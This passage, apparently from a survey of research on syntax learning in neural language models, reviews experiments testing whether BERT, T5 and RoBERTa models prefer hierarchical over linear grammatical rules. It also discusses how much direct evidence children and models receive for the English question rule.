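The weaker reflexive runs got about half the pairs right. Their errors mostly matched the linear rule, although no run followed it consistently. These runs started from the same BERT and saw the same kind of data as the successful ones, so different starting weights in one small layer were enough to weaken the preference for the structural rule.

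### Why BERT failed on *any*

All 20 runs labelled the fine-tuning pairs for *any* perfectly, but only six treated the test pairs consistently. Those six accepted sentences like *Girls who won't feed the horses ride any ponies* and rejected sentences like *Girls who won't feed any horses ride the ponies*. This is the reverse of the correct labels, and it does not follow the linear rule that Warstadt and Bowman had anticipated.

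Warstadt and Bowman identified two rules that would produce this pattern. The linear rule accepts a sentence if *any* comes near the end. The hierarchical rule accepts it if *any* is in the main clause, though this is not the rule of English. The experiment could not distinguish the two because it had no sentences in which *any* is in the main clause but comes early. The failure therefore shows that BERT missed the English rule, but not that it preferred word order.

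They also doubted that *any* was a fair test, because people make a similar mistake. In a 2009 study by Ming Xiang, Brian Dillon and Colin Phillips, people's reading times and brain responses for sentences with a negation in the wrong place before a word like *any* resembled those for grammatical sentences. A model that accepts *Girls who won't feed the horses ride any ponies* could therefore be making a humanlike mistake, but that does not explain why the six runs rejected the good sentences.

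A failure to learn how *any* works is unlikely to explain BERT's 2020 result. In *Investigating BERT's Knowledge of Language*, Warstadt, Cao and colleagues (2019) compared five ways of testing BERT on negative polarity items. They concluded that BERT had learned all the key features needed to judge their sentences, although the methods gave different results for how evenly it had learned them. The 2020 result suggests that a model can represent a grammatical property and still not use it when a simpler one also fits the labels.

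### The 5% calculation

Warstadt and Bowman concluded that BERT had probably acquired some hierarchical bias from raw text, at least outside the case of *any*, and that this cast some doubt on the third premise of Chomsky's argument. To judge how easily unnoticed surface rules could have produced the same results, they supposed that BERT always used such a rule and that it was equally likely to produce any of the four labellings of a test pair. It would then match the hierarchical rule on a given task with probability 1/4. The probability of a match on at least three of four tasks is the sum of two cases:

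P(exactly 3) = 4 × (1/4)³ × (3/4) = 12/256

P(all 4) = (1/4)⁴ = 1/256

The total is 13/256, or about 5%.

The factor of 1/4 is the weakest part of this estimate. A surface rule that fits the fine-tuning data has already been selected for that fit, and the test sentences contain the same words in similar combinations, so a cue that works in fine-tuning will often work on them too. If the probability of a match were 1/2, the total would be 5/16, or 31%.

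The published examples, whose patterns the sentences in the table follow, contain two cues of this kind. In all four reflexive sentences in the table, the acceptable pronoun is the one that matches the first noun, *boy*. In all four tense sentences, the main verb is past, so a sentence belongs to the "present" class exactly when it contains a present-tense verb anywhere. BERT can use either cue without identifying a clause. If the full data sets follow this pattern, BERT could solve the tense task with a surface rule, even though that task is the one best protected against knowledge from pretraining.

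The calculation also treats the four tasks as independent, although they share one pretrained model and one method of generating sentences. In the extreme case, where a single tendency of the model decided all four outcomes, the probability would be 1/4. The calculation counts reflexives as a success, even though some runs were near half. If only the two clear successes count, the chance of doing at least that well is 67/256, or 26%.

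The 5% figure is the probability of the result if BERT relied on surface rules. The probability that BERT did rely on them also depends on how plausible that was beforehand and how well the rival explanation fits. A model with a general hierarchical bias should have succeeded with *any* too. The four results better support a preference that varies by construction than a general one.

### Models that write the question

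Warstadt and Bowman did not run the same tests on a network without pretraining, so they could not rule out that BERT's design favoured the hierarchical rule from the start. They instead cited McCoy and colleagues' networks, most of which preferred the linear rule. The comparison is loose because those networks had a different task, generating questions, and a different linear rule, Move-First.

In 2022, Mueller and colleagues ran the missing control on a harder task, in which the model has to turn a statement into a question. They worried that sorting questions into good and bad might overstate what a model knows about syntax, because improbable word pairs often reveal a bad question. For example, *Have the yak that your unicorns amused hasn't entertained a newt?* opens with the improbable *have the yak*. A model that writes the question itself must choose the first word from the statement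 alone, without such clues.

Mueller and colleagues fine-tuned four pretrained models, T5, BART and their multilingual versions mT5 and mBART, on 100,000 examples, about half of which required only copying the sentence. T5 had been pretrained to restore missing stretches of text, and BART to reconstruct whole damaged passages. In each English question example, one of the two auxiliaries was negative, so the first word of the output showed which rule the model had used. For example, given *My unicorn that hasn't amused the yaks has eaten*, Move-Main produces a question beginning with *has* and Move-First produces one beginning with *hasn't*.

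They added a task of turning active sentences into passives, where the linear rule is "move the second noun to the front". The correct passive of *Her walruses above my unicorns annoyed her quail* begins with *her quail*, but the linear rule gives *My unicorns were annoyed by her walruses*. They also built German versions of both tasks, and later work such as *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (2025) used the German questions and the passives.

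The table gives the share of test sentences for which the output began with the right auxiliary or noun.

| Model | English questions | German questions | English passives | German passives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM from scratch | 11% | 33% | 5% | 44% |
| Transformer from scratch | 7% | 5% | 4% | 7% |
| T5 | 87% | – | 100% | – |
| mT5 | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| BART | 96% | – | 100% | – |
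| mBART | 59% | 82% | 80% | 98% |

The models trained from scratch almost always followed the linear rule when they missed the hierarchical one. They had only one layer each and were far smaller than the pretrained models, so Mueller and colleagues also trained the full-sized networks from random weights, for up to 500 passes through the data. The highest score any of these networks reached during training on English questions was 50%, well below the averages for the pretrained T5, mT5 and BART. The pretrained mBART's average was much closer to the 48% peak of its randomized version, although the pretrained model passed 90% at some points in its training.

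This is better evidence than the BERT study had that the preference came from pretraining, but the network's design also matters. In *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, Mueller and Linzen (2023) compared versions of T5 all pretrained on about 34 billion words of web text, and found that accuracy depended much more on the number of layers than on their width. A shallow, wide model did no better on questions than a deep, narrow one with fewer parameters. Pretraining can give a network the preference, but the network apparently needs enough depth to use it well.

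### How far the preference travels

Even the good models made errors, sometimes moving the right noun but dropping a prepositional phrase. These errors are some evidence that the models were not just picking the output most like a sentence they had read.

Mueller and colleagues fine-tuned mT5 to form English questions and to copy German sentences, then tested it on forming German questions. It nearly always fronted the right auxiliary, even when the subject contained a relative clause, but it also left a copy of the auxiliary in its original place. With passives, it moved the right German noun to the front and followed the rest of the English procedure, mixing *was* and *by* into otherwise German sentences. It had learned a series of steps for English and applied them to the German phrases it could identify.

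mT5 had read both languages in pretraining. Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, tested whether a preference learned in one language carries over to a new one. They pretrained small models on one language, then continued training on English text from which they had removed the sentences that distinguish hierarchical agreement from agreement with the nearest noun. The measure was accuracy on English agreement, where guessing gives 50%.

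| First language | No decisive sentences in it | Decisive sentences included |
|---|---|---|
| English | 56.0% | 61.5% |
| German | 52.8% | 54.5% |
| Russian | 51.1% | 52.1% |
| Japanese | 51.2% | 51.8% |

The gains were small and depended on shared vocabulary. Even with English in both stages, the benefit vanished when the second stage encoded the same words as different symbols. At this scale, about 50 million word pieces per language, what the models learned seems tied more to particular words than to a general expectation that grammar is hierarchical.

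### How many decisive questions the models had read

Pretrained models may also have read questions that directly show which rule is correct, in which case their success is weak evidence that a model can learn the rule from indirect evidence. Mueller and colleagues looked for such questions in mT5's training text. They counted only statements and matching questions that appeared next to each other, because such pairs resemble their task.

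In a sample of 118.3 million English sentences, they found 13 adjacent pairs that differed only in the fronted auxiliary, and all 13 fitted Move-First. To estimate how often a decisive pair would occur, they multiplied the frequency of such pairs by the frequency of sentences with an auxiliary and a relative clause on the subject:

(1.1 × 10⁻⁷) × (4.5 × 10⁻³) ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁰

mT5 had read roughly 3.8 billion English sentences, so it should have met about two decisive pairs. The multiplication assumes that people are as likely to repeat a long, complicated statement as a question as they are a short one, which probably makes even two an overestimate.

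Warstadt (2022), in *Artificial Neural Networks as Models of Human Language Acquisition*, objected that the definition was much too narrow. *Has the man who has gone seen the cat?* is evidence against Move-First even without a statement next to it. Warstadt estimated from a hand-checked sample that such sentences make up about 0.1% of written English, and that the large models in both studies had probably seen about a hundred thousand of them. At the same rate, mT5's 3.8 billion sentences would include nearly four million.

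The 0.1% estimate is shaky because it rests on two sentences with complex subjects, out of 32 that contained a fronted verb and a competing one. It may also be too high, since about three quarters of BERT's training text came from Wikipedia, where questions are rare. But even if it were ten times too high, the training text would still contain thousands of decisive questions.

Warstadt acknowledged that the narrow count is easier to defend for a model that has to turn statements into questions, but the broad count seems right for the argument about innateness. When T5 restores a missing *has* at the front of a complex question, it is trained on the same choice that the later test requires, whether or not the statement is nearby.

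This objection applies more strongly to BERT's question test than to Mueller's, because the rival rule in BERT's test was "front the last auxiliary". In the other 30 of Warstadt's 32 sentences, the subject was simple and the competing verb came later, an arrangement that counts against that rule. BERT's training data probably contained many times more evidence of this kind than evidence against Move-First. Only the tense task is unaffected, because no number of English questions would teach its labels.

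In a later talk, *Language Models and Human Language Acquisition*, Warstadt listed direct evidence in the pretraining text as a confound in both studies. Fine-tuning cannot remove this confound, so before pretraining, the 2022 dissertation removed from the text the sentences that distinguish the two rules.

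## How much pretraining RoBERTa needs to prefer linguistic rules

BERT had been trained on about 3.3 billion words when Warstadt and Bowman tested it, so their experiment could not show when its preference for hierarchical rules arose, or whether a model trained on only as many words as a child encounters would have one. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) pretrained RoBERTa models on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words and gave them all the same ambiguous tasks. They also tested the public RoBERTa, which was trained on about 30 billion words.

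### Representing a feature and preferring it

Warstadt and colleagues say a model represents a feature, such as "the main verb ends in *-ing*", if it can learn from clearly labelled examples to classify new sentences by that feature. They say the model prefers the feature if it relies on it even when a simpler property fits the labels equally well.

A model must represent a feature to prefer it, but it can represent a feature without using it. In 2019, for example, Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen found that BERT relied on surface cues when judging whether one sentence follows from another, even though it represents a good deal of syntax.

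### Twenty ambiguous tasks

To measure both, Warstadt and colleagues built the Mixed Signals Generalization Set, or MSGS (pronounced "messages"). It uses five surface features and four linguistic ones:

| Type | Feature | Present | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | begins with *the* | *The cat chased a mouse* | *A cat chased a mouse* |
| Surface | longer than a set number of words | *The cat chased a mouse* | *The cat meowed* |
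| Surface | contains *the* | *That cat chased the mouse* | *That cat chased a mouse* |
| Surface | *the* comes before *a* | *The cat chased a mouse* | *A cat chased the mouse* |
| Surface | title case | *The Cat Chased a Mouse* | *The cat chased a mouse* |
| Linguistic | irregular past-tense verb | *The cats slept* | *The cats meow* |
| Linguistic | adjective | *Lincoln was tall* | *Lincoln was president* |
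| Linguistic | control construction | *Sue is eager to sleep* | *Sue is likely to sleep* |
| Linguistic | main verb ends in *-ing* | *Cats who eat mice are purring* | *Cats who are eating mice purr* |

In the control construction, one noun phrase has a role in two events. In *Sue is eager to sleep*, Sue is both the one who is eager and the one who would sleep, whereas in *Sue is likely to sleep*, *likely* describes the whole event of Sue sleeping.

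Only the last feature concerns syntactic position. Both of its example sentences contain one *-ing* verb, and a model has to determine whether that verb is in the main clause or the relative clause. The other three features depend mainly on the forms and classes of words. MSGS therefore measures a preference for linguistic rules in general, and only a quarter of its tasks test a preference for hierarchical ones. Warstadt and colleagues also left out several linguistic features that their own models could not detect. One was whether a sentence contains a pair of antonyms. Even with clear training examples, only the public RoBERTa learned to detect this.

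Each linguistic feature paired with each surface feature gives 20 ambiguous tasks. In the training sentences, the two features are always both present or both absent. In the test sentences, exactly one is present, and the correct label follows the linguistic feature. The task that pairs the main verb with the word *the* uses sentences like these:

| Set | Sentence | Main verb in *-ing* | Contains *the* | Label |
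|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | *These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase* | yes | yes | 1 |
| Training | *These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase* | no | no | 0 |
| Test | *These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children* | yes | no | 1 |
| Test | *These reports that all students were building the school had impressed some children* | no | yes | 0 |

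A model that has learned "label 1 if the sentence contains *the*" gets both test sentences wrong. The test sentences also come from different templates than the training sentences, because a classifier trained and tested on the same templates can score perfectly even when the labels are random. Here, the rule "check the first verb" also fails because the main verb is the first verb in both training sentences and the last in both test sentences. For features that depend on particular words, such as irregular verbs, the test uses words that did not appear in training.

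Nine control tasks, one for each feature, have no rival feature. They show whether a model represents the feature at all.

### The linguistic bias score

Warstadt and colleagues summarize a model's choices on an ambiguous task in a linguistic bias score (LBS). It is the Matthews correlation between the model's labels and those that the linguistic rule assigns:

LBS = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

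TP and TN are the numbers of test sentences that the model correctly labels 1 and 0. FP and FN are the numbers that it wrongly labels 1 and 0.

Suppose the test has 100 sentences of each label and the model gets 90 of each right. The score is (90 × 90 − 10 × 10) / 10,000, or 0.8. A model that always follows the surface rule gets every sentence wrong and scores −1, and one that always follows the linguistic rule scores 1. A score of 0 is harder to interpret, since a model that follows each rule half the time gets the same score as one that guesses.

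### Thirteen models

The pretraining text came from Wikipedia and Smashwords, a site for self-published books, in roughly constant proportions. These sources are close to those Google used for BERT. Warstadt and colleagues trained 25 models on each of the three smaller amounts of text and 10 on a billion words, varying the settings. For each amount, they kept the three models of one size that best predicted unseen text.

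The models differed greatly in how well they predicted text. When filling in a hidden piece of a word, the best model trained on 1 million words had a perplexity of 134, meaning it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 134 equally likely options. The best model trained on 1 billion words had a perplexity of about 4.

With the public RoBERTa, this makes 13 models. Each went through the nine controls and four versions of each ambiguous task, one fully ambiguous and three with a few decisive examples mixed in. Warstadt and colleagues repeated everything at three learning rates, which set how strongly each example changes the network. The total number of fine-tuning runs was

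13 × 3 × (9 + 20 × 4) = 3,471.

The comparison is weakest at the top of the range. Only one model was trained on 30 billion words, and its training text also included news and web pages, so it differs from the others in the kind of text as well as the amount. The study has no models trained on between 1 billion and 30 billion words.

### Early knowledge, late preference

Most models did nearly perfectly on most of the controls, but those with less than 100 million words of pretraining learned adjectives and the control construction poorly. For the main analysis, Warstadt and colleagues dropped every run in which the model scored below 0.7 on the control for either feature. A surface preference in the remaining runs therefore cannot result from a failure to learn the linguistic feature.

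The same 12 small models also did well on other tests of grammar. Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020), in *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, trained classifiers to read properties such as parts of speech from the models' internal states. About 10 million words of pretraining produced 90% of the possible improvement on syntactic properties. On BLiMP, the 100-million-word models came within 9 percentage points of people, and further pretraining added only 6 more points. Pérez-Mayos, Ballesteros and Wanner (2021), in *How much pretraining data do language models need to learn syntax?*, found that RoBERTa models with more pretraining encode more syntax but do not always do better on individual syntactic phenomena.

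The results were very different on the fully ambiguous tasks. Every group of models with up to a billion words of pretraining clearly preferred surface rules overall. Only the public RoBERTa preferred linguistic rules overall, and even it adopted the surface rule much of the time. When the surface feature was the presence of *the*, which matched the training labels perfectly, the public RoBERTa was the only model that usually sorted sentences by a linguistic property instead, such as the form of the main verb.

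All the models except those pretrained on 1 million words had the same size and design, so the architecture cannot explain the change. Pretraining must have produced it, though the added news and web text may have contributed as well as the number of words.

The delay may occur because models with little pretraining represent linguistic features in a form that is hard to use. Zhang and colleagues had expected this and measured how much information a classifier needs to recover a feature from a model's states. This measure improved no later than ordinary accuracy did, so it did not support the explanation. They cautioned that their method may not separate how much a model encodes from how easily a classifier can extract it.

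### What a few decisive examples change

Real training data are seldom perfectly ambiguous between a linguistic rule and a surface rule. Warstadt and colleagues therefore replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the 10,000 training examples with examples that fit only the linguistic rule. One such sentence is *These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying the vase*, which contains *the* but is labeled 0. This method, which they call inoculation, measures the strength of a surface bias by how much contrary evidence a model needs to overcome it.

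| Words of pretraining | Decisive examples at which the linguistic rule began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | more than 100, if any number is enough |
| 10 million | between 30 and 100 |
| 100 million | between 30 and 100 |
| 1 billion | between 10 and 30 |
| about 30 billion | already partly winning with none |

These figures pool all 20 tasks, and results varied considerably between pairs of features. When irregular verbs competed with title case, the 100-million-word and 1-billion-word models needed 100 decisive examples to adopt the linguistic rule reliably, while the public RoBERTa needed only 10. The 1-million-word models eventually stopped following the title-case rule but never adopted the linguistic one.

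Inoculation can override the smaller models' bias toward surface rules. A model pretrained on 10 million words will abandon a surface rule if 1 example in 100 contradicts it. This does little to address the poverty of the stimulus argument, which concerns rules for which the learner supposedly gets few or no decisive examples.

### Which surface rules are hardest to resist

Title case was the surface feature that most strongly biased models away from linguistic rules. The presence of *the* and the order of *the* and *a* had the same effect, but less strongly. Most models preferred the linguistic rule to sentence length even without inoculation.

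Part of the reason may be how easily a model can detect each feature. RoBERTa reads text as a sequence of word pieces, and a capitalized word usually has a different piece from the same word in lower case, so title case changes much of the model's input. Detecting length requires something like counting. *More Room for Language* (2024), which ran MSGS on models pretrained with and without retrieved text, found length the hardest surface feature to detect. A model may ignore length because it cannot easily measure it, rather than because it prefers grammatical rules that don't depend on length.

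RoBERTa's overall surface bias on MSGS partly reflects its strong bias toward title case, which matters when comparing the model with children because speech has no capital letters. The other strong surface cues, a common word and its position, do exist in speech.

### Deeper models and simpler text

RoBERTa models pretrained on 10 million and 100 million words, which are child-scale amounts, both had a surface bias. So did the models pretrained on a billion words, ten times the highest estimate for a whole childhood. RoBERTa can learn from raw text to prefer linguistic rules, but it needs far too much text to model a child's learning. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) report in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* that most entries in the 2023 BabyLM competition, which limited models to child-scale text, also preferred surface rules on MSGS.

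However, the rate may depend on the network and the text. Mueller and Linzen examined both with the question and passive tasks from *Coloring the Blank Slate*. Among public T5 models, adding layers raised the share of exactly correct outputs almost three times as much per added parameter as widening the feed-forward part of each layer, and more than five times as much as widening the internal representation of each word. They suggest that deeper networks have more layers in which to combine words into larger and larger phrases, but they did not test this.

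They then pretrained models from scratch on two small text collections. One was 5 million words of transcribed speech from CHILDES, an archive of conversations with children. The other was about 10 million words of Wikipedia, which contained a similar number of sentences because Wikipedia's sentences are longer. The table gives the share of test questions that began with the main auxiliary, as Move-Main requires, for models that differed only in depth.

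| Layers in encoder and in decoder | Speech to children | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49% | 8% |
| 4 | 58% | 35% |
| 8 | 73% | 46% |
| 16 | 70% | 48% |

Models trained on other sources reached a similar level with 100 million words of general web text or of Simple English Wikipedia, which uses short sentences and common words, but they needed a billion words of ordinary Wikipedia. Mueller and Linzen suggest that simple language could help a model discover phrases because it repeats a small vocabulary in many contexts or because it contains many short sentences with an obvious structure. Adding the 5 million words of speech to other text did not help. Accuracy went from 27% to 20% with 100 million words of Wikipedia and from 67% to 60% with web text.

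Five million words is less than many children hear in a year, so this result could close most of the gap that MSGS revealed. Several features of the experiment make it less secure:

- Speech to children is full of questions, and Wikipedia has few. The models trained on speech may have done better because they had seen more fronted auxiliaries, not because the language was simpler. The passive task cannot settle this, since even models trained on 100 million words of Wikipedia got 98% of passives right.
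- Mueller and Linzen chose the length of pretraining that worked best for the speech models on these same tasks, then used it for Wikipedia as well. At 130,000 steps of 16 short passages each, a model went through the 5 million words dozens of times but through 100 million words only about twice. A child hears each conversation once.
- They pretrained each model only once and repeated only the fine-tuning. Accuracy for Wikipedia was 46% with 10 million words and 27% with 100 million, so either chance differences between pretraining runs or the number of passes through the text had a large effect.

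Other comparisons have not found a consistent advantage for speech to children. Bazin and colleagues cite GPT-2 models pretrained on 4.3 million words, which scored 61% on BLiMP whether the text came from CHILDES or Wikipedia. BLiMP does not test which of two rules a model prefers, so the two findings can both be right. But the equal scores are not evidence that simple speech helps models learn grammar faster in general.

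## Training without the sentences that settle the rule

The pretraining text of BERT, mT5 and RoBERTa contained some decisive questions, such as *Has the man who has gone seen the cat?*, so we can't infer much from the models' success about what a learner could do without such direct evidence. Until 2022, linguists had mostly argued about how many of these questions children hear. That year, Warstadt pretrained new models on text from which a program had removed almost all the decisive sentences.

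### How often children hear a decisive question

In a debate published in 1980, Chomsky claimed that a person might live a whole life without hearing a decisive question. Pullum and Scholz (2002), in *Empirical assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, checked this by searching collections of text. The fifteenth question they reached in the *Wall Street Journal* was *How fundamental are the changes these events portend?* Its subject, *the changes these events portend*, contains a verb of its own, so Move-First would have produced *How fundamental do the changes these events portend are?* They also found decisive questions in a play by Oscar Wilde, in the script of a television comedy and in speech to a two-year-old called Nina, who heard *Where's the other dolly that was in here?*

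Pullum and Scholz concluded that at least 1% of questions are decisive. To convert this into a number for a child, they took Hart and Risley's estimate for the families who talked least, 10 million words by age three, with four words to an utterance and 30% of utterances being questions:

10,000,000 ÷ 4 × 0.30 × 0.01 = 7,500 decisive questions

They added that even if their estimate were ten times too high, a child would still hear 750 such sentences, and that defenders of Chomsky's argument had never explained why 750 would be too few.

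Legate and Yang (2002), in *Empirical re-assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, replied that a newspaper is a poor guide to what children hear. They also pointed out that the recording of Nina in which Pullum and Scholz had found their examples contained more decisive questions than any of the other 55. They went through all the adult speech to Nina and to a second child, Adam:

| | Nina | Adam |
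|---|---|---|
| Adult sentences | 46,499 | 20,372 |
| Questions | 20,651 | 8,889 |
| Decisive yes/no questions | 0 | 0 |
| Decisive questions with *where*, *what* and so on | 14 | 4 |
| Decisive share of questions | 0.068% | 0.045% |
| Decisive share of all sentences | 0.030% | 0.020% |

Neither child heard any yes/no questions of the kind Chomsky had discussed, but they did hear some other questions that settle the rule. The 1% estimate was at least 15 times too high for these two children. Still, at Nina's rate, the child in Pullum and Scholz's calculation would hear about 500 such questions by age three.

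Legate and Yang mainly argued that children hear too few of the sentences that settle the rule. Nobody knows how many examples a child needs, so they counted the sentences that could settle other choices between two grammars that children make at about the same age. English-speaking children stop leaving out subjects at around three. Many linguists think they learn that English requires a subject from sentences such as *There is a cat outside*, where *there* has no meaning and only fills the subject position. In a sample of 11,214 adult sentences, 1.2% were like this. German and Dutch children learn at about three to put the verb second in the sentence, and the sentences that show this also make up about 1.2% of what they hear. French children learn where to place the verb relative to *not* and adverbs by about 18 months, from a pattern found in 7% of sentences.

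The youngest child who questioned Jabba was three years and two months old. Legate and Yang reasoned that if children learned Move-Main from decisive questions by that age, those questions should also make up about 1.2% of the sentences they hear. In Nina's case, they were 40 times rarer than that. Legate and Yang concluded that children do not learn from experience that the question rule refers to phrases.

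The comparison depends on identifying the right evidence for each rule. Almost every adult English sentence has a subject, as Legate and Yang note, so a child who learned from all of them would have evidence in far more than 1.2% of sentences. They also base the link between frequency and age on only a few rules.

Warstadt objects that the comparison leaves out indirect evidence. If a child learns about phrases from agreement, passives and relative clauses, the child could need few decisive questions or none. Further counting cannot test this, because as long as children hear any decisive questions, nobody can tell from a count whether they needed them.

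### A learner that passed the test with one word pair

An early attempt to demonstrate learning from indirect evidence used one of the simplest possible learners. Reali and Christiansen, in *Uncovering the Richness of the Stimulus*, trained a bigram model, which predicts each word only from the word before it, on speech to children. The training set had 10,705 utterances to children between 13 and 21 months old, and it contained no yes/no questions with a relative clause in the subject. They then gave the model 100 pairs such as these:

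- *Is the lady who is there eating?*
- *Is the lady who there is eating?*

The bigram model gave the grammatical question the higher probability in 96 of the 100 pairs. This was surprising because a bigram model does not represent clauses. Kam, Stoyneshka and colleagues set out to explain the result in *Bigrams and the Richness of the Stimulus* (2008).

They repeated the experiment with a nearly identical training set and got 87 pairs right. Then they worked out which word pairs had produced each success. The model estimates the probability of a word w₂ after a word w₁ as an average of two terms:

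P(w₂ | w₁) = ½ × count(w₁ w₂) / count(w₁) + ½ × count(w₂) / N

N is the number of words in the training set. If the pair never occurs there, the first term is zero and the estimate depends only on how common w₂ is. *Is the little boy who is crying hurt?* and its ungrammatical partner *Is the little boy who crying is hurt?* each contain three word pairs that the other lacks. The table gives the probabilities of these pairs, multiplied by 100,000.

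| Grammatical question | | Ungrammatical question | |
|---|---|---|---|
| *who is* | 134.84 | *crying is* | 7.18 |
| *is crying* | 0.04 | *who crying* | 0.04 |
| *crying hurt* | 0.03 | *is hurt* | 0.03 |

The second and third rows cancel out, because none of those pairs occurred in training and the words at the end of each pair are the same. So the choice depends on the first row, where *who is* makes the grammatical question about 19 times as probable. Every grammatical question in the test contained *who is* or *that is*, and Kam and colleagues traced 80 of the 87 successes to those two pairs.

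None of the cases of *who is* or *that is* in the training set came from relative clauses. The 12 cases of *who is* came from questions such as *Who is in there?*, and the 23 cases of *that is* came from sentences such as *That is a rose*. The model succeeded because English happens to use the same words to point, to ask questions and to start relative clauses.

Kam and colleagues then varied the test. In one version, they respelled the relative pronouns so that the model treated them as separate words. In another, they replaced them with *the*, since some languages use the same word for both. They also tested other kinds of question, as well as Dutch questions, using a model trained on speech to Dutch children for the latter.

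| Test | Correct | Wrong | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions like the original ones | 87% | 13% | 0% |
| Relative pronouns respelled | 18% | 36% | 46% |
| Relative pronouns replaced with *the* | 18% | 37% | 45% |
| *Is the wagon your sister is pushing red?* | 35% | 15% | 50% |
| *Does the boy who plays the drum want a cookie?* | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| Dutch questions | 32.5% | 55% | 12.5% |

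A child who knows Move-Main can form all of these questions, but the bigram model could handle only the kind that contained its useful pair. Reali and Christiansen had also tested a small neural network and a model that uses the two previous words. Those stronger learners might do better on the other questions, but at the time they had been tested only on the kind that a bigram model can pass. Kam and colleagues therefore claimed only that this experiment had not shown children's input to be rich enough, not that the input is too poor.

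Their analysis also changed how later researchers wrote test sentences. Word pairs such as *who crying* or *that playing* are rare in English, so a language model can reject a sentence containing one without knowing which auxiliary belongs to the main clause.

Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier (2011), in *The learnability of abstract syntactic principles*, avoided this problem by comparing whole grammars instead of individual questions. They argued that a child does not choose a rule for questions in isolation. A grammar with phrases gives a simpler account of the whole language, and a child who adopts it for that reason will have a hierarchical question rule available without hearing a decisive question. Their scoring method favoured a phrase-structure grammar for speech to children, which gives the argument some support.

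Warstadt argues, however, that the handwritten grammars gave the learner a considerable advantage specific to language, since an ordinary neural network almost certainly starts with a much weaker bias toward such grammars.

### Removing the decisive sentences

One way to give a neural network only indirect evidence is to construct that evidence from scratch. Mulligan, Frank and Linzen did this with small artificial languages, adding clear evidence for hierarchical rules other than the question rule. According to Warstadt, the added evidence sometimes made networks rely less on Move-First but never led them to form questions hierarchically in a systematic way. The problem is that nobody knows which indirect evidence matters, and it may be scattered across the whole language.

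Warstadt therefore worked in the opposite direction, starting with natural text, which should already contain all the useful indirect evidence, and removing the direct evidence. This required a program that could recognise decisive sentences among hundreds of millions of others. Warstadt used a parser from spaCy, an open-source language-processing library, to label the grammatical relations between words. The filter deleted a sentence if it met both of these conditions:

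1. It contains an auxiliary that comes before its subject, or it contains a question mark.
2. It contains more than one auxiliary, or it contains an embedded clause.

The filter defines direct evidence broadly, as any sentence in which an auxiliary has moved in front of its subject and another verb could have moved instead. *Has the man seen the cat who has gone?* counts, even though it is consistent with Move-First, because it contradicts the rule "front the last auxiliary". Statements with the same reversal of auxiliary and subject also count, such as those that begin with *Never in history was there*. The main exception is reversals inside a quotation or a tag question. In *"Are we made?" Reid suggested*, a learner could apply either rule to the quotation alone, so the sentence does not favour one rule over the other.

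To check the filter, Warstadt ran it on 11,411 English sentences that people had already parsed by hand. Warstadt then reviewed every sentence where the filter and the human parses led to different decisions, along with a sample of the rest, and estimated these totals:

| | Direct evidence | Other sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Filter deleted | 216 | 210 |
| Filter kept | 2 | 10,983 |

The filter removed 216 of the 218 sentences that were direct evidence, a recall of 99%. Of the 426 sentences it deleted, 216 were direct evidence, a precision of 51%. Warstadt had aimed to favor recall over precision because a missed sentence could spoil the experiment, while a needless deletion removes only a little text. The needless deletions included *Are you the right lawyer to look at this?*, where the second verb is an infinitive and could not have moved, and *You think you're going to get it back?*, where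 nothing has moved.

Direct evidence in this broad sense made up about 2% of the sentences, including the roughly 0.1% that contradict Move-First. If the filter also removes 99% of these contradicting sentences, it leaves about one in every 100,000 sentences. At ten words per sentence, 100 million words of filtered training text would contain about 100 of them, and a billion words would contain about 1,000.

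By Legate and Yang's counts, decisive questions make up 0.02% to 0.03% of the sentences children hear. The filtered text would therefore contain 20 to 30 times less direct evidence per sentence than the speech to Nina or Adam, the two children in those counts.

### Forty-eight models and eight kinds of question

Warstadt trained models with the RoBERTa design on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. Half of the models learned from written English, three quarters of it from Wikipedia and one quarter from self-published books. The other half learned from film and television subtitles, which are closer to conversation, though much of the dialogue is scripted. For each source and amount, Warstadt trained some models on the filtered text and others on ordinary text.

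This gave 16 conditions. Warstadt trained five models for each and kept the three that best predicted unseen text, 48 models in total. The filter removed 5% of the words in the books but only 0.6% of those in Wikipedia, because questions mostly occur in dialogue. Warstadt replaced the removed words with more filtered text from the same sources so that the amount of text would not affect the comparison.

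All the models were first tested on BLiMP as a control, because a poor result on questions would mean little if filtering had damaged their grammar in general. The filtered and unfiltered models did equally well overall and in each of the twelve categories, including the two about questions with words such as *who* and *which*, where the loss of so many ordinary questions might have done harm.

For the main test, Warstadt and two co-authors wrote eight templates for minimal pairs. In four of them, the main auxiliary is also the first, so Move-Main and Move-First both favour the grammatical question. In the other four, only Move-Main does. Three of the four decisive templates produce pairs like these:

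| Template | Grammatical | Ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|
| B | *Is the song she is singing from a film?* | *Is the song she singing is from a film?* |
| C | *Has every cake she has ever baked sold quickly?* | *Has every cake she ever baked has sold quickly?* |
| D | *Can't the guests that bring their dogs sit outside?* | *Do the guests that bring their dogs can't sit outside?* |

Template A produces the classic type, with a relative clause that begins with *that are*. Its ungrammatical versions contain sequences such as *that playing*, which Kam and colleagues had shown can reveal which version is ungrammatical. Templates B and C avoid the problem by leaving out *that* and *who*. In template D, the whole subject is the same in both questions.

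As a baseline, Warstadt trained 5-gram models on the unfiltered written text. A 5-gram model cannot apply either rule across a long subject, so a neural network's results are evidence that it has learned something about clauses only if they differ systematically from the 5-gram model's.

### Clear success only at a billion words

On the classic questions of template A, every group of models scored above chance, and those trained on at least 100 million words did much better than the 5-gram model. Filtering made little difference. On their own, these results would have looked like strong support for learning from indirect evidence.

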